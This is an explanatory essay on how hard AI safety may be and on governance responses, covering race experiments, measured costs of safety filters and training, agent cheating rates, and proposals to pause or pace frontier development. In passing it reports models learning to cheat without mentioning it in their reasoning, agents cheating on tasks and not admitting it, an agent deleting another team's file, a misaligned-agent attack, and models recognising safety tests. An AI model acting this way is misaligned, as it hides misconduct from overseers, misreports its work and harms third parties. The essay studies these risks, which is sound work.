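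Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and their results supported neither. People were about as likely to act unsafely when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. An earlier theoretical race in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) had suggested that players would abandon unsafe development somewhere between those two risk levels, although its payoffs were different.

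The strongest predictor was the rival's last move. In a level race, a player who had just been safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if the rival had just chosen it. Falling behind mattered too, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had just been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one of the two full statistical models (p = 0.048). In the other, the effect was smaller and could easily have been chance (p = 0.113). The estimated pattern was reversed for players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, with those further ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

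Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses failed, so confirming them will take a new experiment. Every group in the game also included a rival, so the results can't show how much more safely people would act without one. The finding about copying has more support than the one in the title. If it holds for companies, developers could copy another developer's visible shortcut even when they are not falling behind.

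### Costs that developers have measured

Several teams have measured the drawbacks of particular safety techniques. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with dangerous weapons from an AI model. The filters are separate AI programs that check users' requests and the model's answers against a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and led it to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests.

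*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reduced both the extra computing power and the wrongful refusals within a year. A check that uses very little computing power, and partly reuses the model's own internal calculations, now screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger filter. The extra computing power fell to about 1%, and wrongful refusals fell to 0.05% of requests. That is about 500 refusals per million harmless requests, compared with the 3,800 that the first system added.

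Unlike these filters, safety training changes the model itself, and it can make the model worse at other things. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained models that solve problems by reasoning in writing to refuse harmful requests. The models became much safer but scored lower on mathematics and science questions. The loss was far greater when the training examples were abrupt refusals than when they included careful reasoning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) avoided most of the loss by restricting the kind of change that safety training could make to the model. The loss in the first study may therefore be due more to a crude training method than to making the model safer.

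OpenAI has studied what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning readable. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without mentioning it. The paper concluded that developers may have to leave the written reasoning alone and accept somewhat less capable or less well-behaved models, a loss it called a "monitorability tax". *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identified extra computing power as one form this tax can take. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall.

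A 1% cost would be at the bottom of Dafoe's easy class and 23.7% would be in his medium class, but his percentages refer to the cost of developing a system, while the filters add to the cost of running one. The filters also deal with only one kind of misuse. A developer needs many such measures, and nobody has published their total cost for a leading model.

### Why the best-behaved model can still have been expensive

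In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes cheating rates for 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

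GPT-6.2 Astra is also among the most capable models. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model, with safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network. So a model can be very capable and seldom cheat, which rules out the crudest form of the trade-off between safety and performance.

A model that beats its rivals on both safety and performance may still have lost some performance to safety work. A developer with more money, computing power and talent can build such a model even if safety work delayed it by months. Similarly, rich households tend to have both bigger houses and more savings than poor ones, though every dollar they save is a dollar they cannot spend on the house. To measure how much performance it gave up for safety, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with the model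 it could have built from the same resources without that work. Comparing it with a Google model doesn't measure this, and comparing two models from one company is not much better. Gray Swan's rate for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon is 8.0%, but the two Gemini models differ in much more than their safety training.

Customers also notice cheating, because an agent that fakes a result has not done the job. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to fix it, and low rates of cheating may partly reflect ordinary competition. Some of Gray Swan's scenarios come closer to Dafoe's leftover part. In one that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. An average score across all the scenarios does not separate harm to the customer from harm to others.

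The rates also depend heavily on the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July the AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### How the cost could change

Even an exact measurement of how much computing power safety takes today would not settle how much it will take later. Suppose a developer now uses 1% as much computing power for safety as for performance, and wants a system with ten times the performance and the same odds of avoiding disaster. Under the equations used by Jensen and colleagues, with α and β at 0.5 as before, performance alone will take 100 times as much computing power. The amount needed for safety depends on how steep the trade-off is.

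| Steepness (θ) | Increase in computing power for safety | Safety spending as a share of performance spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.01% |
| 1 | 100 times | 1% |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 100% |

All three rows start from the same 1%, so an optimist and a pessimist can agree on every measurement made so far and still expect performance penalties that differ by a factor of 10,000. Measuring one technique at several levels of capability would help show whose forecast is more accurate, but Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does.

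The calculation also assumes that the overhead changes smoothly. The filters work because people can describe a dangerous answer, so their overhead may be a poor guide once people can no longer judge a system's work. Safety might then require a new method instead of more computing power, which would mainly delay the developer. None of the overheads above includes the two years with a finished system that Dafoe's imagined pessimist asked for.

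## From difficulty to governance strategy

Each of Dafoe's difficulty classes suggests a policy, but the choice also depends on whether extra time would make AI safer and whether developers would use that time for safety work.

### If safety is easy

Suppose safety adds 5% to the cost of a system. A developer that leaves it out saves a little but risks lawsuits and lost customers. Liability law, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, should persuade most developers to spend the 5%, and ordinary regulation can deal with the rest.

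But liability gives a company worth $500 billion no more financial reason to prevent a $5 trillion disaster than a $500 billion one, because the company cannot pay out more than it has. Getting companies to adopt even inexpensive safeguards against the worst accidents may therefore require a rule that applies before anyone is hurt.

Misuse becomes the larger concern, since a system that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to a criminal. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that under light regulation developers will release highly capable models for anyone to download. Users can strip the safeguards from such models, even if those safeguards were easy to add. In this world governments would worry mainly about who has access to dangerous abilities and how to defend against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

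### If safety takes time

In the medium class, developers can make a safe system, but a rival that skips the safety work will finish first. An agreement to slow down would give all of them time for that work. But because a company that secretly carried on could overtake the rest, the argument for such an agreement also supports checking compliance.

People who put safety in this class don't have to support a slowdown. Those who trust companies' incentives, or expect accidents to correct those incentives, may be content with liability and ordinary regulation.

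### If safety is nearly impossible

Barnett and Scher argue for a halt on the grounds that two extra years are of little use if safety work will take thirty. They compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, and the risk ratings in that comparison are their own judgements.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop AI development together, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
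| US national project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Private companies continue with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting AI development. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be hard to bring about, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage would be stable, because each country's projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists but not enough to keep out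 rival governments.

The loss-of-control column depends on MIRI's view that alignment is extremely hard. Someone who thought alignment was easy would rate that risk low in every row. The halt would still have or tie for the lowest rating in the other three columns, but it would be much harder to justify.

### If nobody knows

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) was an early attempt to plan for all the classes. It described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios and proposed a portfolio of research useful across them. If the evidence pointed to the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic saw its role as warning others. The plan's weak point is that it relies on a company that sells AI to recognise and announce that nobody should build its next product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that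 Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, recommends "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). This means creating the ability to slow AI development even though no one yet knows whether it will be needed. The ability is worth having because governments can leave it unused if safety turns out to be easy, but probably could not build it quickly if safety turned out to be hard.

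### An illustrative calculation

The invented numbers below illustrate how uncertainty about the difficulty of AI safety affects the value of slowing down. They give the risk of catastrophe under ordinary regulation and after a two-year slowdown.

| If safety is | Odds | Risk, ordinary regulation | Risk, two-year slowdown | Share of total risk before | Share of total risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
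| Easy | 40% | 1% | 1% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Medium | 40% | 10% | 3% | 4.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 50% | 12.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | | 16.4% | 11.6% |

The two-year slowdown cuts the total risk by 4.8 percentage points, 2.8 of which come from the medium case. Most of the original risk was in the hard case, but the slowdown removes only a sixth of that risk, compared with 70% of the risk in the medium case. The benefit of slowing down depends on how much safety improves with extra time, so it is not necessarily largest where safety is hardest.

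After the slowdown, the hard case accounts for 10 of the remaining 11.6 percentage points of risk. If a much longer halt could bring the risk in that case down to 10%, the total would fall to 3.6%. All of that further reduction would come from the hard case, which was given a one-in-five chance of being true. On these figures, someone who gave it a one-in-fifty chance would see little reason for a halt. MIRI thinks the hard case is very likely, so it sees little reason for any policy other than a halt.

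The calculation also assumes that slowing down does no harm. If slowing down let a careless developer take the lead, and this added five points of risk in every case, it would do slightly more harm than good.

### What extra time and effort might buy

Estimates of the benefit vary widely with political will. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% in the situation with the most political will and 75% in the one where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In a situation slightly better than the worst, a small team inside an AI company, with limited computing power for reducing risk, tries to get useful safety research out of its AI systems and prepares to hand the work over to a system that is plausibly safe. After weighing how likely and how dangerous each situation is, Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into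 improving the plans for low or moderate political will, where a company's staff and leaders matter most.

The gap between 7% and 75% is far larger than the gain in the invented example. But it combines the effects of time, money and cooperation, so it does not show what two years alone would achieve.

Amodei (2026) comes closer to that question in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, though he doesn't estimate by how much. He thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave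 in informative ways, so researchers would have something to work on.

That is a good reason to think a pause would help technical research more now than it would have in 2023. The argument is weaker for institutions, because diplomats and engineers could have started work on treaties and verification methods without capable models.

Amodei would also spend the extra time on today's models, whereas Dafoe's imagined pessimist wanted two years with the finished system. If the pessimist is right, a year of work on today's models will help much less.

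### What companies and governments have done

The slowdown became a mainstream proposal within a few months. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

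Amodei went further in September for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

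- AI companies give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and training as well as finished models. Banking offers a precedent, since some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
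- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. White writes in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were more mixed.

The first step has advanced furthest. Amodei reported in November that evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic and that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Internationally, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' meeting. The White House and China then agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents. These measures provide information but do not oblige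 any company to slow down.

Amodei now wants legislation that provides for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules for pacing the most advanced models. Anthropic has also taken some voluntary steps. One commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points to a large training run that the company has put off until January 2027.

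Karpf objects that the industry should not police itself, and that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei does say that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without losing commercial advantage, which would appeal more to a leader than to a company trying to catch up. But legislation would partly answer Karpf by moving the decision about pacing from the companies to governments. The harder problem is that governments would still depend on the companies for most of their information.

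### Stopping alone or together

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in an autumn 2026 post, *Against SURA*, that worried companies should not stop on their own, even if an agreement never comes. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander as arguing that a global pause would be best but probably will not happen, so much of the hope for survival rests instead on companies that take alignment seriously staying ahead and spending their lead on safety at the critical moment. On this view, if those companies stopped now, or their most worried employees all resigned, the lead would pass to people who cared less.

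The economics writer Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that careful developers need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions, and that a pause by the leaders would let the others catch up. His post, *Three Points About AI Safety*, was sponsored by the AI company Mechanize.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) replied that the fallback is hard to tell apart from ordinary racing. He asks people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Every developer can believe it is the responsible one, and if they all speed up for that reason, they produce the race they fear. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might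 fail to agree to pause.

Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause would probably fail. But he thinks reasonable forms of stopping would help even the fallback, and that people who resign and explain why do raise awareness.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle option between the two positions, in which a company would stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if no one else paused. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving doubts that a promise to pause if others do would be simpler, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions.

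The downside of Irving's pause is limited. If a developer six months ahead paused for three months and no one joined, it would lose about half its lead. How much that matters depends on how hard it is to make the system safe. If that takes six months of work on the finished system, losing half the lead could be disastrous. If it takes two years, the fallback of using the lead for safety work was unlikely to succeed anyway, and the company gives up little by trying to start a wider pause.

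### Stopping for too long

Some opponents fear that a pause could become permanent. Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that campaigning for a general pause could have this result, and that it would probably do more harm than good. Scientists and regulators soon lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous, but governments have turned other moratoriums into indefinite bans.

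Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research project AI Impacts, thinks stopping too much is a smaller mistake than stopping too little. The main argument for this view is that people can repeal a ban but cannot undo extinction. Barnett's examples weaken this argument somewhat, since a ban that people could repeal may still last for generations. Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

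Even so, the two errors deserve equal weight only if a lasting ban would be as bad as extinction, or is so much more likely that this makes up for its being less severe. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI considerably, even after accounting for the benefits this would delay. He objects that rejecting restraint in every case means accepting death whenever survival requires restraint. But he also worries that international controls could concentrate power, or that democracies could unwisely give up ground to authoritarian states.

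A pause with stated conditions for ending it would answer part of Barnett's objection. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar in November, with companies agreeing not to pass a given level of capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. MIRI's halt is more exposed to the objection because nobody can say when researchers would reach the confidence it requires.

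### Rules for an unknown level of risk

Regulators face a version of the same problem because they must choose rules before they know the risk. In the theoretical race that Han, Pereira and colleagues analysed in 2019, a safety rule helps only when the danger is in a middle range. If the danger is high enough, developers choose safety without a rule. If it is low enough, society gains more from speed, so the rule does harm.

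A rule can also fail by being too weak. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, because the company can leave more of the safety work to the specialist. Stronger standards that bind both can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share of that work.

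Neither model gives much guidance on where the thresholds lie when the possible loss is human extinction. But they do count against the simple policies of regulating lightly until the risk is clear and regulating only the companies that apply AI. Rules that tighten as measured risk rises would fit an unknown risk better, but they require measurements that regulators can trust, which are harder to get when AI models recognise safety tests.

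### Checking that a slowdown is real

Carlsmith names three "security factors" for developing AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to build more capable systems safely, risk evaluation is the ability to judge how dangerous a step would be, and capability restraint is the ability to hold back when necessary. Most alignment research contributes to safety progress. A slowdown depends on risk evaluation and capability restraint, and between rivals it also depends on verification.

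Computing power has been the most promising thing to verify, because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Algorithms are much harder to monitor, and as they improve, a secret project can do more with any chips that inspectors miss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had usually estimated. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a treaty that caps training at 10^26 operations would, after two years, permit a model that would take nine times as many operations to train today.

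In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN concludes that monitoring large computing clusters may already miss dangerous projects, or may soon. Another commenter infers that a pause could not last as long as its planners had assumed. A third points out that Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models but perhaps not the strongest, so the most dangerous abilities may still take more computing power than a secret project could easily hide.

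Limits on computing power could also slow the algorithms themselves, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. METR estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, after allowing for the extra computing power that a company would buy to keep its faster researchers supplied. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

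research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much of it goes to improving capabilities. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%. If the company's total computing power and research labour stayed the same, the formula implies that research would run at 58% of its former speed. Two years of progress would then take nearly three and a half years, a delay about as long as Amodei wants. But 2.7 times as much research labour would cancel the slowdown, and AI systems can supply labour quickly.

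Dean and Larsen warn that simple disclosure would fail against a determined cheater. They think stronger audits could keep the error around 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures for how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents.

Pachocki and Kaplan have considered pretraining loss as a more direct measure of capability. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Better algorithms lower the loss even when computing power stays the same, so a limit on loss would cover some of the progress that a limit on chips would miss. It would not cover gains from the later training.

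Inspectors who want to follow algorithmic progress will need to see the algorithms, which companies have good reason to hide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was carried out at the company's invitation. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An inspection between the United States and China would raise the same problem with far less trust. Carlsmith expects this problem to be especially difficult once an international body has to approve further development as well as forbid it, because judging whether a new system is safe may require members to share methods they are competing to keep secret.
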